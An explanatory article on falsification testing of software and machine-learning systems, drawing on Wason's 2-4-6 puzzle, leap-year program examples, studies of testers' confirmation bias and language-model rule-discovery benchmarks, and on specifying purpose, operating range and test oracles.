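# Falsification testing of software and machine-learning systems

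## Why a rule that fits every observed case can still be wrong

In falsification testing, the tester looks for inputs on which a software or machine-learning system would fail if it were wrong. Testers more often try further cases like the ones the system already handles. The word "falsification" comes from the philosophy of science, where Karl Popper argued that researchers should try to refute their theories instead of collecting evidence in their favour. Testers apply the idea both to programs whose rules a programmer wrote and to models that learn their rules from data. The argument for it is that a rule can fit every observed case and still be wrong. This point of logic applies beyond computing, and a puzzle about three numbers illustrates it.

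In 1960 the psychologist Peter Wason devised a puzzle in which an experimenter thinks of a rule for triples of numbers and reveals that 2, 4, 6 obeys it. The other person can propose more triples, hears "yes" or "no" to each, and announces the rule when sure of it. Suppose the person first guesses "numbers increasing by two". The triples 6, 8, 10 and 1, 3, 5 both get a yes, as would every other triple that fits the guess, because the experimenter's rule is "increasing numbers". The guess is wrong, but only a triple that breaks it can show this. For example, 2, 4, 7 gets a yes, although it would get a no if the guess were right. People who attempt the task mostly propose triples that fit their guess.

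### The guessed set and the true set

Klayman and Ha (1987) showed, in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, that a tester need not always try cases that violate the guess. They compare H, the set of triples that fit the guess, with T, the set of triples that fit the true rule. The guess is right only if H and T are the same. If they differ, H contains a triple outside T (a false positive), T contains a triple outside H (a false negative), or both.

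A positive test tries a case inside H, so it can reveal only false positives, while a negative test tries a case outside H and can reveal only false negatives. Which of these errors exist depends on how H overlaps with the set of cases that fit the true rule, and the tester rarely knows this in advance. In the table, the guess is always "increasing by two" and the true rule varies.

| Guess compared with the true rule | True rule | Can a positive test refute the guess? | Can a negative test refute the guess? |
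|---|---|---|---|
| Narrower | Increasing numbers | No | Yes: 2, 4, 7 gets a yes |
| Wider | Consecutive even numbers, ascending | Yes: 1, 3, 5 gets a no | No |
| Overlapping | Three even numbers | Yes: 1, 3, 5 gets a no | Yes: 4, 6, 2 gets a yes |
| Disjoint | Decreasing numbers | Yes: 6, 8, 10 gets a no, as does every triple that fits the guess | Yes: 6, 4, 2 gets a yes |
| Identical | Increasing by two | No | No |

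In Wason's puzzle, the cases that fit the guess and the cases that fit the true rule cannot be disjoint sets, because 2, 4, 6 belongs to both from the start. A tester who begins without a known example may well face disjoint sets. When the two sets are identical, every test result matches the guess's prediction, but this proves the guess only if the number of possible cases is finite and the tester has tried them all.

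The advice to avoid positive tests fails when the guess is broader than the true rule. A tester who tries only cases that the guess excludes might try 2, 4, 7, then 9, 1, 3, then 5, 5, 5, and hear "no" each time, as expected, without learning that the true rule allows only even numbers. Klayman and Ha therefore distinguish trying cases that the guess excludes from trying the cases most likely to prove it wrong, though both are called seeking disconfirmation. Popper's advice requires the second. In Wason's task the two are the same, because he designed it to trap people who relied on positive tests.

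Klayman and Ha go further and argue that positive testing is often a sound default. Imagine a screening rule that flags one person in a hundred, for a disease that one person in a hundred has. Every healthy person whom the rule wrongly flags leaves one sick person unflagged, so the two kinds of mistake are equal in number. But the flagged group is small and the unflagged group is huge, so mistakes are far denser among the flagged. In symbols, let p be the share of all cases that fit the true rule, and let the guess take in the same share. Write z⁺ for the chance that a random positive test refutes the guess, and z⁻ for the chance that a random negative test does. Equal numbers of mistakes on the two sides mean that

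p · z⁺ = (1 − p) · z⁻, and so z⁺ / z⁻ = (1 − p) / p.

The ratio exceeds 1 whenever the true rule covers less than half of all cases, and it is 99 for the disease. A reader's comment beneath *Positive Bias*, an essay on Wason's puzzle, gives a numerical example. Suppose the hidden rule is that the third number equals the sum of the first two, and the tester guesses that it equals the first minus the second. The triple 4, 6, −2 fits the guess but gets a "no", which refutes the guess. The triple 4, 6, 8 does not fit the guess and also gets a "no", so the tester learns nothing from it.

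The result depends on the guess being about the right size, which it isn't in Wason's puzzle. "Increasing numbers" is itself a minority rule, covering about a sixth of triples, because three different numbers can be arranged in six orders and only one is ascending. "Increasing by two" covers a far smaller share. Someone who suspects their guess is too narrow therefore has a good reason to turn to negative tests. The choice of test also depends on which mistake would do more harm. In Klayman and Ha's examples, an employer who worries most about hiring someone incompetent should check the people judged competent, while a doctor facing a serious infectious disease should look for missed cases among the people who tested negative.

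### Programs and trained models

In a program, the code corresponds to the guess, and the specification, which states what the program should do, corresponds to the true rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Computer Science* describes the philosopher Raymond Turner's view that the specification has authority over the program, so where they differ, the program is at fault.

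In the Gregorian calendar, a leap year is one divisible by 4, except that a century year must be divisible by 400. A programmer who forgets the exception writes a program that accepts every year divisible by 4. It wrongly accepts 1900 but is right for every year from 1901 to 2099, so a tester could try every year in living memory without finding the fault. Because the rule is too broad, only a year that the program accepts can expose the fault. A second programmer excludes all century years, forgetting that those divisible by 400 are leap years. This rule is too narrow, and the fault appears only in years that the program rejects, such as 2000. Neither programmer can tell from passing tests whether the rule is wrong, or whether it is too broad or too narrow.

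The input domain of such a program is the set of all inputs that anyone could give it. An oracle is whatever a tester uses to judge whether an output is right. Here it is the calendar rule; for other systems it may be a second program or a person's judgement. The failure region is the set of inputs on which the system is wrong. Huang, Sun and colleagues (2020) report in *A Survey on Adaptive Random Testing* that failing inputs form strips or blocks of neighbouring values more often than scattered points. The leap-year programs are exceptions because their failures are isolated. A tester who tried 1899 and 1901 would get the right answer both times.

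A trained model gets its rule from a learning procedure, which adjusts the model until its outputs fit a set of examples. Many different rules may fit those examples equally well. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training process underspecified when it could return many models that score about the same on fresh data from the same source. They illustrate this with a textbook model of an epidemic. The transmission rate β and the average number of days D that a person stays infectious are both unknown. Early in an outbreak, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, and the case counts determine only that difference. A rate of 0.2 a day with D = 10 gives growth of 0.1 a day, and so does a rate of 0.6 with D = 2. Both versions fit the early counts, and more data from those weeks would not help to choose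 between them. But starting from a few cases, the first version predicts that about 15 per cent of the population will be infectious at the peak, and the second predicts about 1.5 per cent.

The same team found the pattern in neural networks. They trained 50 copies of an image classifier on the same data, changing only the random seed, the number that determines the random choices made during training. On ordinary test images the copies averaged 75.9 per cent correct, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the images the average fell to 19.7 per cent, and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's score on the ordinary images was a poor predictor of its score on the pixelated ones. The wider spread matters more than the lower average, because it means that training had produced different rules that scored almost the same on the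 usual test.

The ordinary images in that experiment are in-distribution inputs, meaning that they resemble the training data and appear in similar proportions. An out-of-distribution input is one that is very unlikely given the training data or not covered by it at all. A high score on in-distribution inputs is evidence that the model will do well on more inputs of that kind. It does not show which of the many rules that fit those inputs the model has learned, just as a run of triples increasing by two does not show whether the steps have to be equal.

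The term "negative test" has two meanings. For Klayman and Ha, it is a test of a case that does not fit the hypothesis. Software testers commonly use it for an input that the system should reject. CWDS's *Negative Test*, a glossary entry on a Californian government site, gives the example of typing 11 characters into a field that allows 10. The two meanings can conflict. If the hypothesis is "the form rejects every entry longer than ten characters", the 11-character entry fits it and is therefore a positive test in Klayman and Ha's sense. Calling the testers' kind an "invalid-input test" removes the ambiguity and reserves "positive" and "negative" for whether a case fits the hypothesis. "Falsification test" also has a second meaning. *Integrating AI Coding Agents Into Scientific Research* (2026) uses it for breaking the code on purpose to see whether the tests catch it, which most testers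 call mutation testing.

### What a passed test is worth

Popper's central claim was that no number of observations can justify belief in a universal law, while a single contrary observation can count against it. Alex Groce, a software-testing researcher at Northern Arizona University, applies this to programs in an essay on Popper's *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*. He argues that watching a program run correctly, however many times, should not convince anyone that it does what it is supposed to do. In his view, testers improve their understanding of a program by trying hard to prove their current picture of it wrong, and a good test has a high potential to do so. *Scaffold, Not Vocabulary?* (2026) studies a set of instructions for AI coding agents that borrows this idea, telling the agent to ask "what severe test would break my answer if it were wrong?"

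The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra (1970), in *Notes on Structured Programming*, had reached a similar view by arithmetic. His university had bought a machine with a circuit for multiplying two 27-bit integers. There are 2⁵⁴ such multiplications, about 18 quadrillion, and testing them all at some tens of microseconds each would take more than 10,000 years. The machine would perform only a tiny fraction of them in its lifetime, but its users needed all of them to be right because nobody knew which ones it would perform. Dijkstra concluded that testing can reveal bugs but can never show that there are none, and that a convincing case for correctness has to consider how the mechanism works inside.

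How likely is it, then, that a given amount of testing will find a fault? Suppose that the failure region makes up a share p of the input domain, and that the tester picks inputs at random, each independently of the others and with every input equally likely. One test misses the region with probability 1 − p. All n tests miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance that at least one of them hits is therefore

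1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

The first leap-year program, which checks only whether the year is divisible by 4, is wrong on three of the 400 years from 1601 to 2000: 1700, 1800 and 1900. So p is 0.0075, and 100 random tests find the fault with probability 1 − 0.9925¹⁰⁰, or about 53 per cent. Raising this to 95 per cent takes 398 tests, almost as many as testing every year once. A tester who wonders how the program treats century years can find the fault with one test, on the year 1900.

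The formula also shows why testing only familiar cases can miss a fault. The share p must be measured over the inputs the tester actually draws from. The program makes no mistakes between 1901 and 2099, so if a tester draws only from those years, p is zero and so is the chance of finding the fault, however large n becomes. The same applies to someone who proposes only triples increasing by two.

*Miscomputation in software* (2017) describes a disagreement over whether passing a test should raise confidence that a program is correct. On the strict Popperian view, it should not. On the Bayesian view, the program had some probability of being correct before the test, and each pass should raise it. Under the philosopher Deborah Mayo's more discriminating standard, a claim gains credibility by passing a test that would very probably have detected a flaw if one existed. *Falsifying Discriminant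 Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) applies this standard to prediction software. Mayo's standard seems the most useful of the three for a tester, because the formula gives the probability that a set of tests would detect a given fault. A hundred runs on random years would almost certainly expose a fault that affects about one year in ten, so a hundred passes are good evidence against such a fault. The same runs have only a slightly better than even chance of exposing the century fault, so passing them is weak evidence against it.

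Popper's account needs further revision when the claim concerns a rate. A single wrong answer refutes the claim that a program is always right, but not the claim that a classifier labels 76 per cent of images correctly, which allows for many wrong answers. *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics* (2010) judges Popper's ideas about testing plainly inadequate for such statistical hypotheses. Popper himself did not think one stray observation was enough, and *A Falsificationist Account of Artificial Neural Networks* (2022) cites his view that an occurrence nobody can reproduce has no significance for science. A tester who sees a program fail once should therefore try to make it fail again, and one who doubts a stated accuracy has to count errors over a sample of inputs from the range to which the figure applies.

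## How people and language models choose tests

A tester who tries the year 1900 finds the first leap-year fault at once, so it matters which cases people try when nobody directs them. Wason (1960), in *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, gave his 2, 4, 6 puzzle to 29 psychology undergraduates, one at a time. The students wrote down a reason for each triple they proposed, and Wason asked them to announce a rule only when they felt highly confident. Those who announced a wrong rule continued until they found the right one, gave up or went past 45 minutes.

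In Wason's number puzzle, six students were right the first time they announced a rule, 22 were wrong and one never announced a rule. *Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026), which describes later tests of language models on versions of the puzzle, reports that 21 students had found the rule by the end. Wason calculated the ratio of triples that conflicted with the students' written reasons to triples that agreed with them. It averaged 1.79 for the six who were right at first and 0.24 for the 22 who were wrong. Fifteen of the 22 wrote no triple that conflicted with any of their reasons before their first announcement. The 22 tried an average of 3.7 triples before announcing a rule, compared with eight for the six who were right.

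Wason compared each reason with every later triple, not only the triple beside it, so a high ratio can come from frequent revision as well as from deliberate attempts at refutation. These figures are therefore weaker evidence than is often assumed that the successful students set out to refute their guesses. One of the six, for example, began with even numbers rising by two, then tried even numbers rising by four, then 6, 4, 2, which got a "no". She went on to 2, 6, 8 as "even numbers ascending", and finally to 1, 17, 23 as "ascending numbers". Each triple fitted the reason she gave for it, but her later triples did not fit her earlier reasons because she kept changing the reason, one feature at a time.

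Other students held on to their first idea. After more than half of the wrong announcements, the next triple still fitted the rule that Wason had just rejected. Three students announced the same rule again in different words. One of them first proposed that the middle number was the mean of the other two. She then proposed that adding the difference between the first two numbers to the second gave the third.

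Wason considered whether his students had expected a single right answer, as in the number-series questions of intelligence tests. He accepted that this might explain a first wrong announcement, but thought it unlikely for the nine students who announced two or more wrong rules, since they already knew that another rule could fit. With his design, the students' guesses were nearly always narrower than the true rule, so the experiment cannot show how much the habit of positive testing hinders people when a guess is too broad.

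### Software testers

Unlike Wason's students, a software tester usually has a specification to work from. Teasley, Leventhal and colleagues (1994), in *Why Software Testing Is Sometimes Ineffective*, ran two experiments in which people with varying expertise tested software. They tended to test only the functions that the specification described. Calikli and Bener (2015), in *Empirical Analysis of Factors Affecting Confirmation Bias Levels of Software Engineers*, report that testers in the team's laboratory and field studies were four times as likely to choose a test that should make the program run as one that should break it. This ratio is close to the one for Wason's unsuccessful students, although the two count different things.

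Leventhal, Teasley and Rohlman (1994), in *Analyses of factors related to positive test bias in software testing*, varied the testers' expertise, the completeness of the specification and whether the program contained errors, to see what might weaken the preference for positive tests. The preference appeared in every condition. Greater expertise and fuller specifications each reduced it somewhat, and the presence of errors sometimes increased it. In a second study, testers talked aloud while they worked, and the researchers concluded that the testers based their hypotheses on the specification. This would explain why a fuller specification helps. If a specification for a booking form describes only what happens to valid dates, a tester who follows it will mostly enter valid dates. If it also states how the form should respond to 30 February, the tester has a reason to enter that too.

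The evidence on expertise is less clear. Both 1994 papers report a partial benefit, whereas Calikli and Bener cite the same group's work as showing that experienced testers are as biased as novices. In their earlier studies, Calikli and Bener found no significant difference between experienced and inexperienced engineers, but they measured bias with Wason's number puzzle and written logic questions, not with the tests that engineers wrote. Experience may well teach engineers which inputs tend to break programs without changing how they approach a number puzzle.

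Calikli and Bener had also found that developers who showed more bias on these measures worked on code with more defects. More defects also reached release in modules tested by more biased engineers. These are correlations from working companies, where code difficulty and team habits may affect both bias and defects.

Deadlines may also bias people's choice of tests. In *Confirmation bias and time pressure*, Salman, Turhan and colleagues (2023) studied how people design test cases from a specification. The original experiment, with 42 graduate students in Oulu, Finland, had shown no clear effect of time pressure. The researchers then ran three replications and analysed all four experiments together. Participants wrote significantly more tests that agreed with the specification than tests that departed from it, and time pressure increased the imbalance. This joint result deserves more weight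 than the original because it rests on more data. But results differed between sites, and no site characteristic that the researchers examined explained why, so the effect may not be the same in every team. Salman and colleagues suggest leaving the tests that agree with the specification to automated suites and having people focus on the others.

### Relevance and context

Testers can have good reason to follow the specification. It usually describes what customers use most, so it makes sense for someone with one afternoon for testing to check those functions first. In *‘Good’ Organisational Reasons for ‘Bad’ Software Testing*, Martin, Rooksby and colleagues observed the work of a small software company and argue that each organisation has to define for itself what rigorous testing means. They see what makes a good test scenario or adequate coverage as a practical question that testers have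 to settle within the organisation.

A similar defence applies to Wason's students. Someone who hears that 2, 4, 6 fits a rule may assume that the experimenter picked a typical example. In ordinary conversation, someone illustrating "increasing numbers" would more likely offer something like 3, 11, 40, so the students' guess was reasonable given the example. Klayman and Ha also showed that positive tests are often the better choice when the guessed rule covers about as many cases as the true one.

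This defence is persuasive against the charge of faulty logic, but the tests still miss inputs that users will enter, such as 30 February, when the specification doesn't mention them. The defence does matter when choosing a remedy. If testers' attention follows the specification, adding the missing cases to it may help more than teaching testers logic. The effect of fuller specifications in Leventhal and colleagues' experiment also suggests this.

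### Language models

Programmers now also ask language models to write tests, including tests that check a stated property on many generated inputs. Jhaveri and colleagues examined how such models choose cases by asking them to work out 16 hidden rules about triples of numbers. They report results for eleven models, counting three Qwen3 models twice, once answering directly and once after writing a long chain of reasoning. Each of the eleven played 80 episodes. An episode opened with a triple that fitted four rules, including the hidden one. For example, 79, 43, 31 fits "all prime", "never increasing", "all positive" and "contains a prime". In each of the 45 rounds that followed, the model stated its current guess and proposed a triple to test.

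With plain instructions, the success rate ranged from 6 per cent for the smallest Qwen3 model, answering directly, to 73 per cent for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All eleven proposed more positive tests than negative ones. Across models and instructions, those that used a larger proportion of negative tests tended to succeed more often. However, the results for the three Qwen3 models that appear twice suggest that the explanation is not simply that negative tests produced the success.

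| Model | Success, answering directly | Success, with long reasoning | Negative tests per positive test, answering directly | Negative tests per positive test, with long reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 6% | 21% | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Qwen3-14B | 23% | 34% | 0.72 | 0.19 |
| Qwen3-32B | 33% | 41% | 0.50 | 0.14 |

With longer reasoning, all three models succeeded more often, even though a smaller share of their tests were negative. They must have improved in some other way, perhaps by inferring more from each answer or generating more candidate rules. Some hidden rules, such as "all cube numbers", were also narrow enough that positive tests could expose a guess that was too broad.

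Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi (2026), in *FALSIFYBENCH*, used categories of things instead of numbers, partly because the 2, 4, 6 puzzle is probably in models' training data. A model might be given a pocketed bat, a skimmer (a bird) and a tarsier, and have up to 20 turns to discover that the hidden category is "animal". If it guesses "vertebrate" and tests a trout, a robin and a wolf, every answer is yes, which is consistent with the guess. Testing an ant, a snail or a spider refutes the guess, because the answer is still yes and none of these is a vertebrate. The researchers drew the examples from a subcategory of the answer so that most first guesses would be too narrow.

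Each of 12 models played 100 games. OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Chat won the most, at 75 per cent, and the best model without extended reasoning won 41 per cent. Models that used a larger share of positive tests tended to win less often (rank correlation −0.78). The same pattern held within models. GPT-5.2-Chat used positive tests about 20 per cent of the time in games it won and 50 per cent in games it lost.

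Bertolazzi and colleagues counted the tests that refuted the current guess, as well as the negative tests. The count of refuting tests is more useful, since asking whether three stones fit the category would be a negative test of "vertebrate" but would refute nothing. The share of refuting tests ranged from 18 per cent for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick to 59 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, and models that relied on positive tests had the lowest shares.

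In the games they lost, the models also often stopped guessing categories and proposed rules about the words themselves, such as "all items start with the letter a". GPT-5.2-Chat did so at least once in 92 per cent of its lost games. This may be more a symptom of failure than a cause, because losing games last longer and give the model more chances to propose such a rule.

Both designs have limits that bear on the choice of tests:

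- Jhaveri and colleagues counted an episode as a success if any of the 45 guesses was right, and the model received no feedback on its guesses. Wason's students had to commit themselves, so the models' success rates say little about knowing when to stop testing.
- Bertolazzi and colleagues built their games so that negative tests would usually work best. The strong correlation shows which models adopted the strategy that suited these games, and would probably be weaker if the guesses tended to be too broad.
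- In the category games, each model also acted as its own oracle through separate calls. It judged whether the items fitted the hidden category, and it labelled each test as positive or negative. People checked a sample of the judgements about items and guesses, and errors there had no clear effect on success, but this does not validate the labels.

Newer models have replaced most of those in the two studies, so the success rates describe the particular systems tested and are not a current ranking.

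### Two ways to prompt better tests

Wason argued that a person can refute a rule without having a replacement for it. They only need a case that resembles the earlier successes but breaks the rule. Psychologists developed two techniques that help people find such cases, and Jhaveri and colleagues turned both into instructions for language models.

The first technique, dual goals, replaces one unknown rule with two. Triples that fit the hidden rule are called DAX and all others are called MED. Before each test, the model states a guess for each rule, and the answer is then "DAX" or "MED" instead of "yes" or "no". If the DAX guess is "increasing by two" and the MED guess is "anything else", the triple 2, 4, 7 is a natural example to try for MED. The answer "DAX" shows that both guesses are wrong. The technique uses the habit of positive testing, because a positive test of the MED guess is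 also a negative test of the DAX guess.

The second technique is thinking in opposites. The model picks one feature of an example and proposes a triple that reverses it. Starting from 2, 4, 6, it might reverse "even" and try 3, 5, 7, which gets a yes, so evenness probably does not matter. Reversing "equal steps" might give 2, 4, 9, which also gets a yes. Reversing the order gives 6, 4, 2, which gets a no, suggesting that order is part of the rule. Wason's successful student had worked in much the same way without instruction.

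| Average success | Plain instructions | Thinking in opposites | Dual goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six models with long reasoning | 42% | 55% | 57% |
| Five models answering directly | 19% | 25% | 13% |

Jhaveri and colleagues' main result, a rise from 42 to 56 per cent, is an average over the two techniques and matches only the results for models with long reasoning. Models that answered directly did worse with dual goals. The effect also varied by kind of rule. With dual goals, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 14 of 15 episodes about positive and negative numbers, up from 6, but only 8 of 15 about odd and even numbers, down from 13. Thinking in opposites seems the safer default because it did not lower any model's overall success rate. However, its instructions also told the model to test triples that contradict its current idea, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of this advice from the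 effect of reversing features.

Negative tests seem to help most when the hard part is thinking of alternatives. In a further check, the researchers gave three Qwen3 models a list of 12 possible rules, so the models did not have to come up with alternatives themselves. They told the models that all the rules were equally likely and allowed four tests. Thinking in opposites roughly doubled the ratio of negative to positive tests in the two larger models, but the success rate rose by only two percentage points in one and not at all in the other.

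Training can also make a model think in opposites without being told to. Jhaveri and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B on tests it had proposed while thinking in opposites. Its success rate under plain instructions then rose from 41 to 64 per cent. On a different puzzle, about which objects switch on a machine, it rose from 57 to 77 per cent.

### A routine for testers

A tester can combine the two techniques into a routine and follow it by hand. The studies tested the techniques on puzzles, not software, so the case for using them here depends on the similarity between the two. The leap-year programs are the example.

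1. Write down what the program should accept and, separately, what it should refuse. For a program that does more than accept or refuse, describe two kinds of behaviour instead. Work from the specification and the users' needs, not from the code.
2. Choose a case of each kind and write down the expected result before running it. Here 2024 should get a yes and 2023 a no.
3. Take a case that passed and list its features, including those that seem irrelevant. The year 2024 is divisible by 4, belongs to this century and is not a century year.
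4. Reverse one feature and keep the others where possible. The year 2100 is still divisible by 4 and still in the twenty-first century, but it is a century year.
5. Write down the expected result, run the case and compare. The calendar rule gives a no for 2100, and the program that checks only for divisibility by 4 answers yes. If the result is as expected, go back to the list and reverse another feature.
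6. Repeat the exercise from a case that the program should refuse. The year 1900 is a century year that is not divisible by 400. Reversing the second feature leads to 2000, which exposes the program that wrongly excludes every century year.

Step 6 is easy to skip because a correct refusal seems to complete the test. But the second program's errors are all among the years it refuses, so a tester who starts only from accepted years may never find them. Step 3 takes the most thought. A tester who does not notice that 2024 is not a century year will reverse its other features, see the expected results and miss the first fault. It therefore helps to have a second person write their own list without seeing the first.

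## Stating the purpose, the range of inputs and what counts as a failure

A tester of the leap-year programs can write down the expected result for any year before running a case, because the calendar rules determine it. Few systems have such complete rules, and no output can count as a failure until someone decides what the system is for. For example, suppose a program estimates a parcel's weight from a photograph and is usually wrong by about 200 grams. A warehouse manager who only needs to know how many lorries to send can ignore that error, but a post office that charges by weight cannot use the program.

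Climate scientists had the same difficulty with the CMIP6 generation of climate models. *When is a model inadequate for a purpose?* (2022) describes how they excluded some of these models, or gave them less weight, when estimating future warming, but not when estimating some other variables.

### Adequacy for a purpose

Scientific models contain deliberate simplifications, so researchers usually know from the start that a model is not literally true, and they learn nothing by showing that it is literally false. The philosopher of science Wendy Parker (2020) argues in *Model Evaluation* that they should instead test whether the model is adequate for a particular purpose.

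She distinguishes success on one occasion from reliability in a type of use. A model is adequate on one occasion if using it on that occasion achieves the purpose. It is adequate for a type of use if particular users, following a particular method in particular circumstances, are very likely to achieve the purpose whenever they use it. Her example is a model that predicts whether the sea will rise above preset danger levels along a coast in the next 48 hours. The users are forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center, and the circumstances include a climate like today's and computers that have power. Testers nearly always want to know about a type of use, because a right answer on one occasion may be luck.

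On this view, an accurate model with excellent equations can still fail to explain anything to users who cannot follow them. Some might object that this blames the model for its users' limitations. Parker replies that the model is judged inadequate only for that use, and that the best remedy may be to change the method and keep the model.

Her account also explains how much evidence a test provides. The most direct test is to try the model on a sample of the uses in question. The strength of the evidence depends on the size of the sample and on whether the cases are random, unusually easy or unusually hard. Sometimes nobody wants to run the direct test. For example, engineers will not wait for a reactor to leak to test whether a model can predict where the radioactive material would go. They can check the model against the spread of other materials elsewhere, but accurate predictions over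 flat ground are weak evidence that it will work for a reactor among hills.

One objection to judging everything by purpose is that a developer can rescue any failed system by narrowing its purpose to exclude the failures. Parker does not discuss this objection, and one of her replies may seem to invite it. When it is unclear whether a model is adequate for one purpose, she suggests asking whether it is adequate for a related, easier one. For example, climate models might show what could happen even if nobody can establish that their predictions fall within a stated margin.

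Giving up a claim that the evidence does not support is reasonable. The trouble starts when the same results serve both to choose the narrower purpose and to confirm it. Suppose that a classifier misses 8 per cent of pneumonia cases at each of four hospitals, that the limit is 5 per cent, and that the test includes 50 cases from each hospital. A hospital will appear to meet the limit if the classifier misses no more than two of its 50 cases. The probability of this is

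0.92⁵⁰ + 50 · 0.08 · 0.92⁴⁹ + 1225 · 0.08² · 0.92⁴⁸ ≈ 0.226.

The chance that at least one of the four hospitals appears to meet the limit is 1 − (1 − 0.226)⁴, or about 64 per cent. A developer who then announces that the classifier is "for use at hospital C" is probably relying on a chance result.

Testers should write down and date the system's purpose before testing, so that nobody can excuse a failure by narrowing the purpose afterwards without it showing. A narrower purpose is a new hypothesis and needs new test cases. The original failure should stay on the record, since people may go on using the system for the original purpose.

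Stating a purpose in advance is harder for people who do not know who will use their work. Wallis (2026), in *A challenge for adequacy-for-purpose views of data modeling*, uses a case from microbiome research to argue that adequacy for purpose can be a poor standard when one group produces data and another uses it. Developers of general software libraries are in a similar position. They can state which inputs the library accepts and what they guarantee about the outputs, but whoever builds a product on it has to state the purpose and test again.

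### What the statement should contain

A tester needs five decisions in writing:

- The use: who receives the output, and what they do with it.
- The operating range: the part of the input domain in which the system should work. For vehicles and other autonomous systems, engineers call it the operational design domain.
- The required behaviour outside that range. The system might reject the input, give an answer with a warning, or hand over to a person. Handing over is only safe if the person is ready to take control, so the statement should also give the time allowed.
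- The tolerated error: how far an output may be from the right answer, and how often it may be further away than that.
- The worst acceptable single failure. An error rate of 1 per cent permits one failure in every hundred uses, but does not distinguish a delay of a minute from a death.

A system's operating range can differ from the range of its training data. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, illustrate this with a traffic-sign detector for European roads. A Chinese sign is outside the detector's operational design domain, so no promise of safety covers it. A rare European sign that appears in only a few training images is inside the domain, although the detector may never have learned it. If the detector misreads the European sign, the lack of examples does not excuse the failure. The developer must either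 improve the detector or withdraw the claim that it works on European roads.

### Deciding whether an output is right

Even a complete statement of purpose may not tell the tester what the right output is for a particular input. Software researchers call this the oracle problem. It is worst when people write a program to find an answer they do not know. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, surveys the partial solutions. The table shows several of them applied to the leap-year programs, along with a fault that each one misses.

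| Partial oracle | How a tester would use it | A fault it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Reference implementation | Compare the answers with those of a separately written program | Both programmers forgot the rule about century years |
| Earlier version | Compare the answers with those of the previous release | The previous release already had the fault |
| Property | Check that no two consecutive years are both leap years | The program accepts 1900 |
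| Metamorphic relation | Check that a year and the year 400 years later get the same answer | The program accepts both 1900 and 2300 |
| Crash detection | Treat every crash as a failure | The program gives a wrong answer without crashing |

A metamorphic relation connects the outputs for two or more related inputs, so a tester can check them without knowing the right output for any of the inputs. Barr and colleagues give the example of a program that computes eˣ. A tester who doesn't know the value of e to the power 0.3 can still check that the program's outputs for 0.3 and −0.3 multiply to 1, apart from rounding. A program that breaks the relation is wrong, but satisfying it doesn't prove a program correct, since one that returns 1 for every input would also pass.

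In the survey's terms, an oracle is complete if it accepts every correct behaviour, and sound if every behaviour it accepts is correct. The eˣ relation is complete but not sound, so a failure is much more informative than a pass. Whether a test finds a fault also depends heavily on which check the tester picks. Both faulty leap-year programs satisfy all the properties and relations in the table, but counting leap years exposes both faults, even if the tester doesn't know which years are wrong. Any 400 consecutive calendar years include exactly 97 leap years, while the program that forgets the century exception gives 100 and the one that excludes all century years gives 96.

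When no automatic check is good enough, a person has to judge, and people make mistakes too. Barr and colleagues cite an experiment with Daikon, a tool that infers likely properties of a program from its runs. People asked to sort the true properties from the false ones misclassified half of the false ones.

For learned systems the oracle is often a set of labels that people have given the test cases, and a small share of wrong labels can badly distort the result. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 patients have pneumonia, and that the doctors who label the X-rays recognise all 100 but also wrongly mark 18 of the other 900 as having it. Their labels are right for 98.2 per cent of the patients. A perfect classifier would flag only the 100 who are ill, so the test would record 18 misses among 118 supposed cases. That is a miss rate of about 15 per cent, three times a limit of 5 per cent.

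Label errors can also hide a classifier's mistakes. A classifier trained on the same doctors' labels may learn to repeat their mistakes and flag all 118 patients, in which case the test would record no errors. Rechecking only the cases where the classifier and the labels disagree would miss these shared mistakes. It is safer to have other experts relabel a random sample, preferably using better evidence such as a later scan. The tester can then estimate the label error rate before deciding whether the labels are accurate enough to test the limit.

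### A statement for a parcel-price rule

An online shop has a program that sets the postage for a parcel. Its statement is as follows.

- Use: the shop adds the price to the customer's bill automatically.
- Operating range: parcel weights in steps of 0.01 kg, up to 30 kg. A parcel of up to 2 kg costs 5, one of over 2 and up to 10 kg costs 9, and one of over 10 and up to 30 kg costs 15, in the shop's currency.
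- Outside the range: the program rejects everything else.
- Tolerated error: none.
- Worst acceptable single failure: none. Every wrong price, wrongful rejection and wrongful acceptance is a fault.

The rule is precise about 2 kg and 10 kg, where programmers often slip, because "up to" includes the limit and "over" excludes it. From 0.01 to 30.00 kg there are 3,000 possible weights, and the rule gives a price for each. It is much less clear about several other entries:

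- "Up to 2 kg" literally includes 0 kg and −3 kg, so a program that charges 5 for a parcel of negative weight follows the wording. The shop surely wants to reject −3, but 0.00 could be the honest reading for a very light envelope.
- A scale may show 2.004 kg. The program could reject it as not being a multiple of 0.01, round it to 2.00 and charge 5, or round it up to 2.01 and charge 9.
- "Rejects" could mean an error message, a blank or a special value such as −1. If the billing program does not know that −1 means rejection, it may take 1 off the customer's bill.
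- Customers may type "2,00" with a decimal comma, or enter the weight in pounds.

The statement also does not rank the faults, and a tester with little time would want to know which matters more. Charging 5 for a 12 kg parcel costs the shop 10, while accepting a 45 kg parcel could injure the person who lifts it.

Dobslaw, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and Feldt (2020) observe in *Boundary Value Exploration for Software Analysis* that most specifications of any size are incomplete, vague or partly unwritten. They argue that when a program's behaviour changes at an unexpected point, the error may be in the description rather than the code. They found such a case in the date library of the programming language Julia. Version 1.1.1 has a function that returns the latest possible date, but the library also accepts the day after it. A tester can report the conflict, but someone responsible for the library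 has to decide whether to change the date the function returns or the dates the library accepts.

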